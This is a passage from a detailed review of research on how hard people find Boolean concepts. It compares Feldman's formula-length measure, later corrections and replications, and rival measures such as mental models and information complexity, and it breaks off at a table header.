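In the type V example, the first three positive examples are all the red objects except the small circle. They shrink to "red and not (small and circle)", which has three literals. The small yellow circle needs three more, for a total of six:

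(red and not (small and circle)) or (yellow and small and circle)

Feldman shortened types III and IV in the same way. Type VI resists shortening, because no two of its positive examples differ in only one feature, so no feature ever becomes irrelevant. The only saving comes from mentioning colour twice instead of four times:

(red and ((big and triangle) or (small and circle))) or (yellow and ((big and circle) or (small and triangle)))

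Feldman's published lengths for types I to VI are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matches the order in which people find them difficult. However, *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) reported shorter formulas for some concepts, and the new lengths no longer give the right order. Errors in the 1994 replication also rise with Feldman's lengths. Students made about 4 mistakes at length 1, 13 at length 4, between 24 and 30 at length 6, and 57 at length 10.

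Six types are a weak test, though, because they have only four different lengths. Almost any measure that ranks type I first, type VI last and type II correctly will appear to fit well. Feldman therefore tested many more concepts.

### Forty-one types of concept

Feldman sorted concepts into families by their number of features and their number of positive examples. The family 3[4] has three features and four positive examples, so it consists of the six Shepard types. Families in which more than half the objects are positive are unnecessary, because swapping the labels turns each of their concepts into one that has fewer positive examples but divides the objects in the same way. For instance, a concept with five positive and three negative examples becomes one with three positive and five negative.

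The experiments covered all 41 types with three or four features and two, three or four positive examples. These types fall into six families. Thirty-five of them appeared in two versions. In the *Up* version, the smaller set of objects was positive, and in the *Down* version, the larger set was. Feldman called this difference *parity*. The other six, the Shepard types, have only one version because their two sets are the same size. This gave 35 × 2 + 6 = 76 versions to learn.

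| Family | Types | Objects on the screen | Study time | Participants | Concepts per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3[2] | 3 | 8 | 10 s | 20 | 48 |
| 3[3] | 3 | 8 | 15 s | 22 | 48 |
| 3[4] | 6 | 8 | 20 s | 27 | 18 |
| 4[2] | 4 | 16 | 10 s | 44 | 24 |
| 4[3] | 6 | 16 | 15 s | 45 | 24 |
| 4[4] | 19 | 16 | 20 s | 57 | 38 |

The objects were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants read that they would see examples of a new species and should learn to tell them from other amoebas. For each concept, the computer randomly assigned the features to the variables in the formula, so that an especially eye-catching feature could not make one type of concept easier to learn.

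The study screen showed all the objects, sorted into examples and non-examples. It stayed up for five seconds per object in the smaller set, so a person learning a 4[2] concept had ten seconds whether the screen showed two examples and 14 non-examples or the reverse. Feldman chose these times to make the six families about equally hard overall. Every object then appeared again in random order, and the participant pressed a button to classify it.

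The proportion of correct answers fell as Boolean complexity (formula length) rose, and participants did better on Up versions than on Down versions by a roughly constant margin. Across the 76 versions, predicting scores from complexity and parity (Up or Down) gave about half the total squared error of predicting the average score every time (R² = 0.50).

Formula length accounts for only part of this. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that parity alone explained almost 20% of the variance. Length and parity are independent, because the Up and Down versions of a concept have formulas of the same length, so length accounts for roughly 30%.

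Feldman also looked at each family separately, averaging the Up and Down versions to remove the effect of parity. The share of variance that length explained ranged from 0.37 in one family to 0.98 in others. High values are weak evidence in the two smallest of the six families, which contain only three types each, because a straight line often passes close to three points by chance.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Feldman's empirical "law" that difficulty is directly proportional to Boolean complexity. Longer formulas went with worse performance in every family, a striking regularity across so many kinds of concept, but half of the variance remained unexplained. Feldman acknowledged this and noted that the unexplained differences were largest for concepts with four features and for Down versions. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird add that Feldman's data did not reproduce the precise order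 of the six Shepard types.

### What accuracy after a fixed time measures

Feldman gave participants one brief look of fixed length and measured how much they got right, so his experiment did not record how quickly anyone learned. Accuracy is related to speed, but the size of a difference in accuracy can depend on when it is measured. In the 1994 replication, types V and VI were one percentage point apart in trials 17–32 and 11 points apart in trials 65–80. A single early test might have led Nosofsky and his colleagues to conclude that the two types were equally hard. The evidence that people learn shorter rules *faster* therefore comes mainly from the six Shepard types, while Feldman's experiments show that accuracy falls with length over a much wider range.

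The display showed every answer at once, so an unlucky order of examples or a poor choice of what to ask about could not make a concept look harder than it was. It also means we can learn little from the results about how people search for a rule when they see objects one at a time and must revise their guesses.

We also can't tell from the scores where people went wrong. A participant who failed on a complex concept may never have found the pattern, or may have found it and forgotten it before the test. Feldman did not ask participants to describe what they had learned.

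The short study time may have encouraged people to look for patterns. In the 4[4] family they had 20 seconds for 16 amoebas, or little more than a second each. Few people can memorise pictures that fast, so anyone who noticed a pattern had a large advantage. With several minutes to study, participants might have memorised the objects individually, and the length of the formula might have mattered less. Feldman's experiments did not test this, because every participant in a family had the same study time.

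Comparisons between families need care. A participant who gave every object the same label could score 14 out of 16 (88%) in the 4[2] family, by choosing the label of the larger set, but only 50% in the 3[4] family. Feldman also warned against reading too much into results that combine families, because study time partly determined how hard each family was. Within a family, the number of objects, the study time and the score for a constant answer are all the same, so they cannot explain why accuracy fell as formulas grew longer.

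ALCOVE's success on the six types also weakens the case that *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* makes against theories that people learn concepts by storing examples. A model can store examples and still learn concepts with short formulas more easily, at least among those six.

### Why "and" is easier than "or"

Feldman used parity to explain why people learn "red and triangle" faster than "red or triangle". The "and" rule is the Up version, with one positive combination of colour and shape, and the "or" rule is the Down version, with three. This explanation works only if Up versions are easier in general.

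The experiments supported the premise. Participants did better on the Up versions in all five families that had both Up and Down versions, including families whose concepts look nothing like a simple "and" or "or". Earlier researchers had also found that the make-up of the positive set affects learning. So the advantage of "and" is probably not specific to that word, and it doesn't refute the difficulty claim.

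The simplicity principle does not predict the parity effect, because swapping the labels of a concept never changes the length of its formula. Negating a formula replaces each "and" with "or", each "or" with "and", and each literal with its opposite. The negation of "red and triangle" is "yellow or circle", which still has two literals. A learner who cared only about formula length would therefore find both versions equally hard. Feldman accepted that complexity could not explain the effect, whereas Vigo (2009) proposed a rival measure of complexity that takes the number of positive examples into account.

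Part of the parity effect might also come from how people guess. If participants who have forgotten an object tend to answer that it is not an example, they would score higher in Up versions, where most objects are non-examples, and lower in Down versions. The proportion of correct answers is not enough to distinguish this guessing habit from better learning.

Parity does not account for all the differences between connectives, either. A conditional rule such as "if it is red, it is a triangle" excludes only red circles, so it amounts to "yellow or triangle". Like "red or triangle", it has two literals and three positive combinations, so Feldman's two factors predict that the two rules are equally difficult. Yet conditionals are harder than disjunctions in the usual order of difficulty, which Lyle Bourne described in 1970 and experimenters had found at least a dozen times. This is possibly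 because people find the absence of a feature harder to work with than its presence, while Boolean complexity counts plain and negated literals the same.

Prior knowledge can reverse the advantage of "and" rules over "or" rules. *Learning from complex stimuli* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs of a child or an adult either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water. The balloons also varied in colour and size. After each photograph, participants said whether it was an "Alpha" and then heard the correct answer, until they had six right in a row. They needed an average of 18.0 trials to learn a rule with "and", compared with 30.8 for a rule with "or".

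Other participants had to predict whether the balloon could be inflated. *Are Concepts Consistent with Prior Knowledge* gives the two rules as "small and yellow" and "adult or stretching". These participants took 29.1 trials to learn the rule with "and" but only 9.4 to learn the rule with "or". Most people know that stretching a balloon makes it easier to blow up and that adults have stronger lungs than children, so participants had reason to suspect the second rule before they saw any photographs. Neither the number of literals nor parity can explain the difference, because both rules have two literals and "small and yellow" should be easier according to parity.

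## Do the results hold with correct formulas and in repeat experiments?

Prior knowledge is one reason why formula length can fail to match difficulty. Two other problems are more damaging because they affect the six Shepard types, where the match seemed exact. Some of the formula lengths Feldman published are too high, so the prediction was partly wrong. The types' order of difficulty, which the lengths are meant to predict, also changes with the objects people see and the instructions they receive.

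### A shorter formula for type III

Feldman shortened each formula by factoring, which does not always produce the shortest version. In 2006 Vigo checked the six types with a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method, a well-established technique in Boolean algebra. For every pair of positive examples that differ in only one feature, the method drops that feature. It repeats this step on the shortened terms until no such pairs remain, then selects the smallest set of terms that covers all the positive examples.

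The type III concept in the previous section has four positive examples: the big red triangle, the big red circle, the small red triangle and the big yellow circle. Feldman's formula for it has six literals:

(red and not (small and circle)) or (yellow and big and circle)

Under the Quine–McCluskey method, an object can belong to more than one pair. Three pairs differ in a single feature:

| Pair of positive examples | Feature to drop | Remaining term |
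|---|---|---|
| big red triangle, big red circle | shape | big and red |
| big red triangle, small red triangle | size | red and triangle |
| big red circle, big yellow circle | colour | big and circle |

These terms do not shorten any further. The small red triangle appears only in the second row and the big yellow circle only in the third, so the formula needs both of those terms. Together they already cover the other two objects, which makes "big and red" unnecessary. Four literals remain:

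(red and triangle) or (big and circle)

In words, triangles belong if they are red, and circles belong if they are big. Factoring did not find this formula because it grouped the big red circle with the other red objects. The big yellow circle then needed three literals of its own.

Type IV takes one more step. For "at least two of big, red and triangular", merging pairs gives "big and red", "red and triangle" and "big and triangle", which is six literals, no better than before. But two of these terms contain "big", and mentioning it only once saves a literal:

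(big and (red or triangle)) or (red and triangle)

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list the corrected lengths for all six types. Only types III and IV change.

| Type | Feldman's length | Corrected length |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 |
| III | 6 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 |
| VI | 10 | 10 |

### What the corrected lengths still predict

The six types form 15 pairs. In the classic order of difficulty, the two types differ in 12 pairs and tie in the three pairs among types III, IV and V. The corrected lengths still predict 11 of the 12 differences. Type I has the shortest formula, type VI has the longest, and type II has a shorter one than types IV and V. The exception is types II and III, which now tie at four literals, although students in the 1994 replication made about twice as many errors on type III. The corrected lengths also predict that type III is easier than type IV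 and type IV easier than type V, but people found the three about equally hard.

The correction barely changes the overall fit. With either set of formula lengths, a straight line explains about 95% of the variance in the six average error rates from 1994, because types I and VI lie so far from the rest that they largely determine the slope. But the corrected lengths no longer match the order of difficulty exactly.

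The comparison between types II and III also matters more than most, because type II's advantage was the surprising result of 1961. In its shortest form, each rule consists of two pairs of literals joined by "or". The type II rule mentions only two features, while the type III rule mentions all three, but counting literals does not capture this difference.

There were also errors beyond the six types. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that nine of the 41 types in Feldman's experiments have shorter formulas than the published ones, and that using the correct lengths weakens the predictions overall. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird agree, and add that allowing "exclusive or" as a single connective also weakens the predictions.

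### The rules that learners find

In *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning*, Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau (2007) applied a new minimisation procedure to a larger catalogue of concepts that Feldman had published in 2003. They revised the complexity of 148 of its 253 basic types, or 58%. These included two of the Shepard types, and the resulting order of complexity again did not match the experimental results.

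Lafond and colleagues also ran experiments and found that participants used rules that were not the shortest available. They explained these rules with RULEX, a model of a learner who tries out simple rules and stores exceptions to them. A learner who starts with "red" has two exceptions in each of the examples of types III, IV and V, which would explain why the three types are about equally hard. Feldman's six-literal formulas have the same structure, a rule about red objects with a correction. To reach the four-literal rule for type III, the learner would have to abandon "red", which mostly works, and treat triangles and circles separately.

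This suggests that difficulty may depend on the length of the rule people find with a limited search, rather than the shortest rule that exists. Vigo calls the version with Feldman's published lengths the "weak" model and the version with the true minimum lengths the "strong" one, and the weak model predicts the results better. But the revised claim needs an account of how people search, to specify in advance which of several formulas should predict difficulty. Feldman's factoring can't simply serve as that account because, according to Vigo, Feldman acknowledged in 2003 that factoring alone may not plausibly describe what people do.

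The experiment with three switches and a light is another reason to doubt the strong version. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the correct shortest formulas did not predict how difficult participants found the task. Most of the participants' own descriptions listed alternatives joined by "or".

### Colours instead of shapes

All of this assumes a particular order of the six types, but that order can change while the formulas stay the same. In a 1996 experiment by Nosofsky and Palmeri, type II lost its advantage. The objects were rectangles of plain colour that differed in hue (purple-blue or purple), brightness and saturation. Psychologists call such features *integral*, in contrast to *separable* features such as size and shape, which people can easily attend to one at a time.

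The procedure was nearly the same as in 1994. Each participant learned one type, with 48 people per type. The types ranked I, IV, III, V, II, VI from fewest errors to most, so type II fell from second place to fifth. Its differences from types III and IV were statistically significant, but its difference from type V was not.

Participants did worse on type II than on type IV even when they could ignore hue. This counts against the explanation that type II was hard because the two hues were harder to tell apart in pale colours than in strong ones. Nosofsky and Palmeri cautioned that the colours may have been harder to distinguish overall, since participants learned all six types more slowly than in the earlier studies, and that this could have affected how well participants directed their attention. ALCOVE, the model that stores examples, reproduces the new order of difficulty if it does not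 learn to shift attention between features.

Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, argue that psychologists have mistaken the exception for the norm. They call I, IV, III, V, II, VI the "general order" and the classic order "paradigm-specific", because the classic order appears only when adults classify objects with separable features. As evidence for the general order, they cite the colour experiment, studies of monkeys and children, and a 1961 calculation. In that calculation, Shepard and his colleagues used the mistakes people made when learning a separate name for each object to predict how hard each type would be if people confused the same objects when sorting them into groups.

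The evidence for the name "general" is limited. The study of monkeys had only four animals and averaged types III, IV and V together. The study of children, aged 3, 5 and 8, left out types V and VI and found no significant difference between types III and IV. Both studies and the colour experiment found that type II is harder than its neighbours, but they do not share the full order of difficulty.

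A defender of the simplicity principle can set the colour experiment aside because people could not easily pick out the features in the formulas. That objection does not apply to experiments in which people can easily tell the features apart and type II still loses its advantage.

### Less familiar features and different instructions

In 2002 Love taught people the types using patterned squares, which varied in features such as border colour, surface texture and the presence of a diagonal line. People can attend to each of these features separately, but the differences are less obvious than the difference between a square and a triangle. When participants learned from feedback, types II and IV did not differ in average accuracy, although more people reached 95% accuracy on type II. Other participants only rated how pleasant the squares were and learned the categories incidentally. For them,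 type II was harder than type IV and as hard as type VI.

Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, followed this up by testing 109 students on the same squares. Each student learned type I, II or IV over at most 72 trials, and stopped early after a perfect block of 12.

| Type | Accuracy during learning | Accuracy in a later test | Students who reached a perfect block |
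|---|---|---|---|
| I | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| II | 71% | 82% | 44% |
| IV | 72% | 82% | 26% |

In Kurtz's experiment, students were about equally accurate on types II and IV, and the difference in how many reached a perfect block was not statistically significant. The training was short, but at a similar stage of the 1994 replication (trials 65–80), type II led type IV by nearly 12 percentage points. In Kurtz's last block (trials 61–72), students made 17% errors on type II and 19% on type IV, a difference of only two points. One weakness is that Kurtz always assigned the features in the same way, so the diagonal line, for example, mattered in every version of type II. Love had tested the features beforehand to make sure they were about equally noticeable, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

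A second experiment used 24 squares with five features. One group learned an exclusive or on two of the features. Another learned a "family resemblance" category, in which members have most of a set of typical features, as in type IV. The exclusive-or group was now more likely to master its category but made more errors while learning. A third group also learned by family resemblance, but saw only clear cases with four or five of the typical features, and did better than the exclusive-or group. Formula length does not predict this result, because both categories have rules of four literals. The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)", where each letter is a different typical feature, separates the clear cases.

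Kurtz and four colleagues later reviewed earlier studies and ran new experiments. Pape and colleagues summarise this work as showing that type II is no easier than types III, IV and V unless the instructions encourage people to form rules or attend to particular features. Making the features harder to put into words also reduces or reverses type II's advantage, according to Moreton's (2015) literature review in *The comparative study of inductive bias*.

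If words matter, giving people names for the features might help them learn type II, and a 2014 study by Fotiadis and Protopapas found that it did. *No Effect of Verbal Labels for the Shapes on Type II Categorization* describes an attempt to repeat the finding, in which some participants spent two consecutive days learning names for abstract shapes while others learned to pair the shapes with ideograms. The names made no difference to how well people learned type II. So it remains unclear whether language itself gives type II its advantage, or whether instructions to look for a rule and features with familiar names both lead people to test hypotheses more deliberately.

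### Three experiments online

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis, 2013) repeated a series of well-known experiments there, including the one on the six types, to find out whether psychologists could rely on the site.

In the first of their category experiments, 228 people each learned one type from feedback, 38 per type, with Love's patterned squares. They learned type I about as fast as the students in the 1994 study, but they were much slower on the other types, and many never mastered them. The error rate for type II was similar to those for types III, IV and V, though people needed slightly fewer blocks of trials to master type II.

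Crump and colleagues then looked for a fault in the method by testing whether better pay would speed up learning. They taught types II and IV to another 82 people, paying half of them $0.75 and the other half $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50 for correct answers. The better-paid group had fewer dropouts but learned no faster.

Misunderstood instructions turned out to be a better explanation. Some people had written afterwards that they thought the rule changed from one block to the next. In a third experiment, 200 new participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could begin, and the researchers replaced the squares with the simple geometric figures of the 1994 study. This brought the results for types I and IV close to those from the laboratory. About 50 people learned each of the four types tested, and the share who reached the standard of two perfect blocks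 in a row was:

| Type | Participants who reached the standard |
|---|---|
| I | 100% |
| II | 73.1% |
| IV | 56.4% |
| VI | 44.8% |

This is the classic order, but the learning curves, which track errors block by block, again showed people learning types II and IV at about the same rate. The 17-point gap between the two types in the table is also just short of conventional statistical significance for groups of this size, and Crump and colleagues call type II's advantage "marginal". They point out that a 2011 laboratory study by Lewandowsky also found similar learning rates for the two types, so the weak advantage is probably not just due to distracted people working at home.

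Love, Kurtz, and Crump and colleagues all found that more people mastered type II than type IV, but that the average number of errors was about the same for both. A likely reason is that partial knowledge helps more with type IV. A learner who notices a single feature can classify most type IV items correctly, but can still only guess in type II. Average errors therefore make type IV look easier to master than it is. The share of people who master a concept is arguably the fairer measure for testing the difficulty claim, since a formula's length is the length of the complete rule.

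### Patterns of sound

Exclusive or also occurs in languages. In Swedish, a stressed syllable that ends in a consonant has either a long vowel or a long consonant, but not both. Moreton tested whether adults learn sound patterns of types I, II and IV in the same order as visual categories. The words came from an invented language. They had two or three syllables, the stress fell on the first or second syllable, and the consonants were either stops, such as "b" and "t", or fricatives, such as "f" and "s".

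About 48 people took part in each of six conditions. For each type of pattern, one group only heard words that followed the pattern. The other was told to look for a rule, chose between a correct and an incorrect word, and learned after each choice whether it was right. In a final test, everyone chose between new words without feedback.

People who had not looked for a rule scored close to chance on type II. Among those trained without feedback, scores on type I were clearly above chance, and scores on type IV were not significantly lower than on type I. More surprisingly, people who had looked for a rule also scored at chance on type II and did no better on it than on type IV. Only one person described the type II rule more or less correctly, as shorter words ending in one kind of consonant and longer words in another, and that person scored 91% on the test. On type IV, nobody named all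 three relevant properties, but the 14 people who named at least one averaged 76%, almost exactly the score a one-feature rule would give.

These results are weak evidence about the order of difficulty among people who find rules, because hardly anyone found the rules for types II and IV. But they show that looking for a short rule isn't enough when the features are hard to notice. The final test was also stricter than the usual one. In the classic task the same eight objects repeat, so a participant can finish by memorising them. In an earlier experiment on type I sound patterns, Moreton found that of the 38 people who gave 16 correct answers in a row during training, 11 scored near chance on new words. None of the 11 could name the relevant property, and they had probably just memorised the training words. Some participants who were counted as having learned a concept in the classic experiments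 may have done the same.

### Which comparisons are stable?

Type I was the easiest in every experiment above that used visible objects and included it. Type VI was usually the hardest, although type II was just as hard in Love's incidental condition, and the gap between types IV and VI in the last online experiment was only 12 points. In *Comparing methods of category learning*, Morgan and Johansen (2020) review the replications and similarly conclude that type I as the easiest and type VI as the hardest are "fairly reliable", while the order in between varies.

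Morgan and Johansen's own experiment shows that the objects can matter a lot even when their features are separable. Students classified drawings of rocket ships that varied in wing width, stripe length and booster size. After more than 300 trials, they were still far less accurate on types II, V and VI than students in the 1994 experiment had been with simple shapes. Morgan and Johansen conclude that the classic shapes are unusually well suited to short verbal rules.

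The position of type II therefore varies between experiments, and so does the order among types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult with simple shapes but not with colours. This affects how much the corrected formulas count against the difficulty claim, because the tie between types II and III at four literals clearly conflicts with the 1994 data but not with experiments where type II has no advantage. However, no count of literals over hue, brightness and saturation can explain the colour experiment, because type II was harder there than type IV, which has the longer formula.

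The stable comparisons also provide little support for the simplicity principle over its rivals, because a learner who merely generalises from one object to similar ones would find type I the easiest and type VI the hardest too. The advantage of type II would distinguish the two accounts, and it appears most clearly when people know to look for a rule and can easily name the features.

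## Do other measures of a concept's structure predict difficulty better?

The correct shortest formulas for types II and III both have four literals, but students in the 1994 replication found type II much easier. Psychologists have proposed several other measures of a concept's structure that might predict difficulty better. One type III concept can show how four of them work. It includes the big red triangle, the big red circle, the small red triangle and the big yellow circle.

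### Regularities that all the examples obey

In 2006 Feldman introduced *algebraic complexity*, which breaks a concept into simple regularities that each rule out some objects. The positive examples of the type III concept all obey two:

- If an object is a triangle, it is red.
- If an object is a circle, it is big.

The two regularities rule out the two yellow triangles and the two small circles. That leaves only the positive examples, so the regularities define the concept.

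The *degree* of a regularity is the number of conditions before its conclusion. Both of these regularities have degree 1. "It is red" has degree 0, and "if it is small and red, it is a triangle" has degree 2. Feldman takes a minimal set of regularities that defines the concept, multiplies the number of regularities at each degree by that degree's weight, and adds the results. According to Vigo, the weights rise in equal steps and sum to zero, and their absolute values sum to one, so for three features they are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The type III concept has two regularities of degree 1, so it scores 0. Type I has one of degree 0, so it scores −0.5. Type VI needs a separate regularity of degree 2 for each of its four negative examples, so it scores 2.

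A negative score can't be a length, but other weights turn the measure into a description length. Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, weight each regularity by its degree plus one, which is the number of literals needed to state it. With these weights, types I to VI score 1, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 12. The score is still a count of literals, but in a language where every description is a list of such regularities.

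Algebraic complexity can also be applied to features with more than two values, which Boolean complexity does not handle easily. Aitkin and Feldman taught 14 students categories of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. The students studied all nine objects for 15 or 20 seconds and then classified them from memory. Accuracy fell as algebraic complexity rose, a statistically significant trend. But complexity explained only 6% of the variance when the categories split the objects into groups of three and six, and 11% when the groups were four and five. These figures are not comparable with the 50% from Feldman's earlier experiments, because differences between students added to the unexplained variance. The reported statistics imply that each data point was one student's score on one category.

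### What survives a change of one feature

Vigo measures how much a concept stays the same when one feature changes. In the type III concept, changing the size of each positive example swaps the big and small red triangles, which both belong to the concept, but turns the two big circles into small circles, which do not. Half of the positive examples therefore remain in the concept when their size changes. The same is true when only their colour or only their shape changes.

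The concept's *degree of invariance*, Φ, combines these proportions in the same way as the formula for distance in three dimensions:

Φ = √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

If p is the number of positive examples, the concept's *structural complexity* is

Ψ = p / (Φ + 1)

The complexity of the type III concept is 4/1.87, or about 2.14. In the type II concept "big triangles and small circles", changing the size or shape of any example takes it out of the concept, but changing its colour does not. The concept's Φ is 1 and its complexity is 4/2 = 2, slightly lower than that of type III.

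The advantage of type II comes from squaring the proportions, which gives extra credit to a feature that makes no difference at all. Without the squares, the proportions add up to 1.5 for type III and 1 for type II, so type III would be simpler. The full order, from simplest to most complex, would then be type I, types III and IV together, types II and V together, and type VI. This is close to the order of difficulty people showed with colours. Vigo justifies the extra credit by assuming that complete invariance in one feature helps learners more than partial invariance in several.

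### Counting mental models

According to the theory of mental models, people reason by imagining possibilities, and a problem becomes harder as the number of possibilities grows. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird apply this to concepts. A learner starts with one model for each positive example and merges two models when they differ only in an irrelevant feature. In the type III concept, the two red triangles merge into "red triangle" and the two big circles into "big circle", so the learner has to keep only two models in mind.

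Type II also reduces to two models, "big triangle" and "small circle", so this account produces the same tie as the corrected formula lengths. The results match because merging models uses the same step as shortening a formula, and each model corresponds to one of the alternatives in an "or" list. But a model counts once however many features it includes, while each feature in a formula adds a literal.

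Counting models also gives a reason why "and" is easier than "or". The rule "red and triangle" needs one model, while "red or triangle" needs two ("red" and "yellow triangle"). Structural complexity makes the same prediction, with scores of 1 for "and" and 1.54 for "or". Neither measure needs the parity factor that Feldman added to formula length.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird find further support in the mistakes people make when they interpret descriptions. One description was "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", where "or else" means that exactly one part is true. A red square would make both parts true, so only red objects that are not square belong, but most participants listed red squares. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose that people imagine each part being true without keeping track that the other part must then be false. Participants did well on control descriptions that produced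 as many models but no false instances. This is good evidence that people think in terms of possibilities when they read a description, though it does not show that they do so when they learn a concept from examples.

### The uncertainty that remains

Pape and colleagues use Shannon's *entropy* to measure how uncertain someone would still be about an object's category after learning some of its features. The uncertainty is 1 bit if half of the objects with those features belong to the category, about 0.81 bits if one or three out of four do, and zero if all or none do.

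For the type III concept, the calculation has four steps:

1. With no features known, four of the eight objects belong, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. Suppose one feature is known. Three of the four big objects belong and one of the four small ones does, so knowing the size leaves 0.81 bits. Knowing the colour also leaves 0.81 bits, but knowing the shape leaves 1 bit, because half of the triangles and half of the circles belong. The lowest value is 0.81.
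3. Any two features divide the eight objects into four pairs. In two of the pairs both objects have the same label, and in the other two they differ, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits.
4. With all three features known, no uncertainty remains.

The *information complexity* is the sum, 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.31.

Taking the lowest value at each step assumes that the learner can pick out the most useful features. For a learner who cannot, Pape and colleagues take the average instead, which raises type III's second step to 0.87 and its total to 2.37. Type II scores 2 with the lowest values, which ranks it as easier than type III, and 2.67 with the averages, which ranks it as harder. They propose using the lowest values for features that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and shape, and the averages for features such as hue and brightness.

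| Type | Algebraic complexity | Structural complexity | Mental models | Information complexity (lowest) | Information complexity (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.5 | 1.66 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | 0 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| III | 0 | 2.14 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 0 | 2.14 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 0.5 | 2.34 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Only the version of information complexity that uses the lowest values gives exactly the classic order, including the three-way tie. Structural complexity comes close. Vigo writes that algebraic complexity also predicts the classic order, but its scores do not separate type II from types III and IV. Of the measures in the table, only the average version of information complexity gives exactly the order that Nosofsky and Palmeri found with colours.

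A measure that predicts the correct order of difficulty may not give the best numerical fit. Information complexity explains 83% of the variance in the average error rates from 1994, compared with about 95% for formula length. The average version of information complexity explains 97% of the variance in the colour experiment.

Information complexity may also explain why type II's difficulty ranking varies so much when the features are easy to separate. Knowing one feature of a type II object doesn't help to classify it, but knowing the two relevant features is enough. Pape and colleagues speculate that people who test features one at a time learn type II slowly, while those who test pairs learn it quickly. The average result would then depend on how many people of each kind took part.

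### Which measure fits Feldman's data best?

The 76 versions in Feldman's 2000 experiments provide a broader test than the six types. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the number of mental models explains 57% of the variance in accuracy, algebraic complexity about 50%, and structural complexity about 42%. Feldman's original lengths had to be combined with parity to predict accuracy as well as algebraic complexity did.

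Goodwin and Johnson-Laird used mental models and algebraic complexity together to predict accuracy, and each explained some variance that the other did not. This suggests that neither measure captures everything that makes a concept hard. They propose that two concepts with the same number of mental models can still differ in difficulty, perhaps because the models in one share more structure.

The ranking of the measures is uncertain. If we treat the 76 versions as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the mental-model figure is roughly 41% to 70%, which includes the figures for the other two measures. A direct test of the difference would be more sensitive, since the measures predict the same scores, but the difference is only seven or eight percentage points.

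The result for structural complexity also depends a lot on which versions are analyzed. Vigo reports that it explains 64% of the variance across 41 versions, one for each type, compared with 42% for the corrected formula lengths. The figure for structural complexity drops to 42% when the 35 Down versions, in which the larger set is positive, are added. One likely reason is that its formula exaggerates the effect of parity. For example, when a four-feature concept has two positive examples that differ in one feature, the Up version has a structural complexity of 1. The Down version, with 14 positive examples, has a structural complexity of about 5, which is higher than that of type VI. Feldman's participants also did worse on Down versions, but the gap varied much less from concept to concept.

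Study time also complicates any analysis that combines families, because participants had more time to study concepts with more positive examples. A measure that correctly predicts those concepts would be harder with equal study time could therefore fit the data worse.

Several measures fit the same data fairly well, which is unsurprising because they respond to much of the same structure. When two positive examples differ in only one feature, that feature can drop out of part of a formula, the mental models of the two examples can merge, and each example stays positive if that feature changes. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* reports that even a simple neural network, which uses no formulas, tends to need more training on concepts with longer formulas. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence for any one account of what learners do.

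Concepts for which the measures make different predictions provide better tests. Mental models and the corrected formula lengths imply that type III is easier than type IV, while structural complexity and the lowest-value version of information complexity imply a tie. In the 1994 replication, the two types did not differ significantly in difficulty. That favours the measures that predict a tie, even though mental models fit Feldman's larger set of concepts best.

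Testing the measures on new data also helps, because researchers devised all four after Feldman published the 2000 results. Pape and colleagues used later experiments in which Vigo taught Ohio University students concepts about flasks. In the 4[4] family, which has 19 types, information complexity explained 92% of the variance and formula length explained 69%. But formula length did clearly better in three of the other five families, including the six Shepard types. These lengths came from Feldman's 2003 catalogue, and Lafond and colleagues had already revised many of its entries. Which measure predicts difficulty better therefore depends on the family, and formula length can do better even with values that are not the true minimum.

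### Three switches and a light

A measure can predict which concepts are difficult without describing how people represent them. In switch experiments published in 2011, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird looked at representation more directly by asking people to put each concept into words. Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues describe the procedure in *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts*. Twenty-eight students worked on nine concepts. For each one, they started with all three switches off, chose settings to test, and saw whether a light came on. They could not take notes. When they thought they understood the system, they wrote in their own words when the light would be on.

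The descriptions mostly listed alternatives, as the mental-model account predicts, and only 2% were shortest Boolean formulas. But many went beyond "and", "or" and "not". Some participants wrote that two switches had to be in the same position, and others counted how many switches pointed to the right. Some described when the light would be off and added that it was otherwise on.

A second experiment produced the same pattern and showed that the right words can make a hard concept easy. In one concept, the light is on when the three switches are "all on or all off". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird write that every theory predicts this concept to be difficult, yet people found it easy. Its two positive settings differ in all three switches, so the models cannot merge, and changing any one switch in either setting turns the light off. Among concepts with two positive examples out of eight, it has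 the highest score, or ties for it, on formula length and on each of the four newer measures.

This is a problem for both the mental-model account and formula length, and Goodwin and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that no existing theory explains how people arrive at such descriptions. The result is compatible with the idea that short descriptions make concepts easier, but it undermines the assumption that people describe concepts only by joining statements about individual features.

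### Predicting who gets a concept right

The fits to Feldman's data are for average accuracy, which may not describe any particular person. Kettner and colleagues therefore used the switch data to test whether the measures could predict each person's correct and incorrect answers. They gave each participant a separate threshold and predicted that the participant would describe a concept correctly if its score was below that threshold, and incorrectly otherwise.

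| Basis of prediction | Average share of answers predicted |
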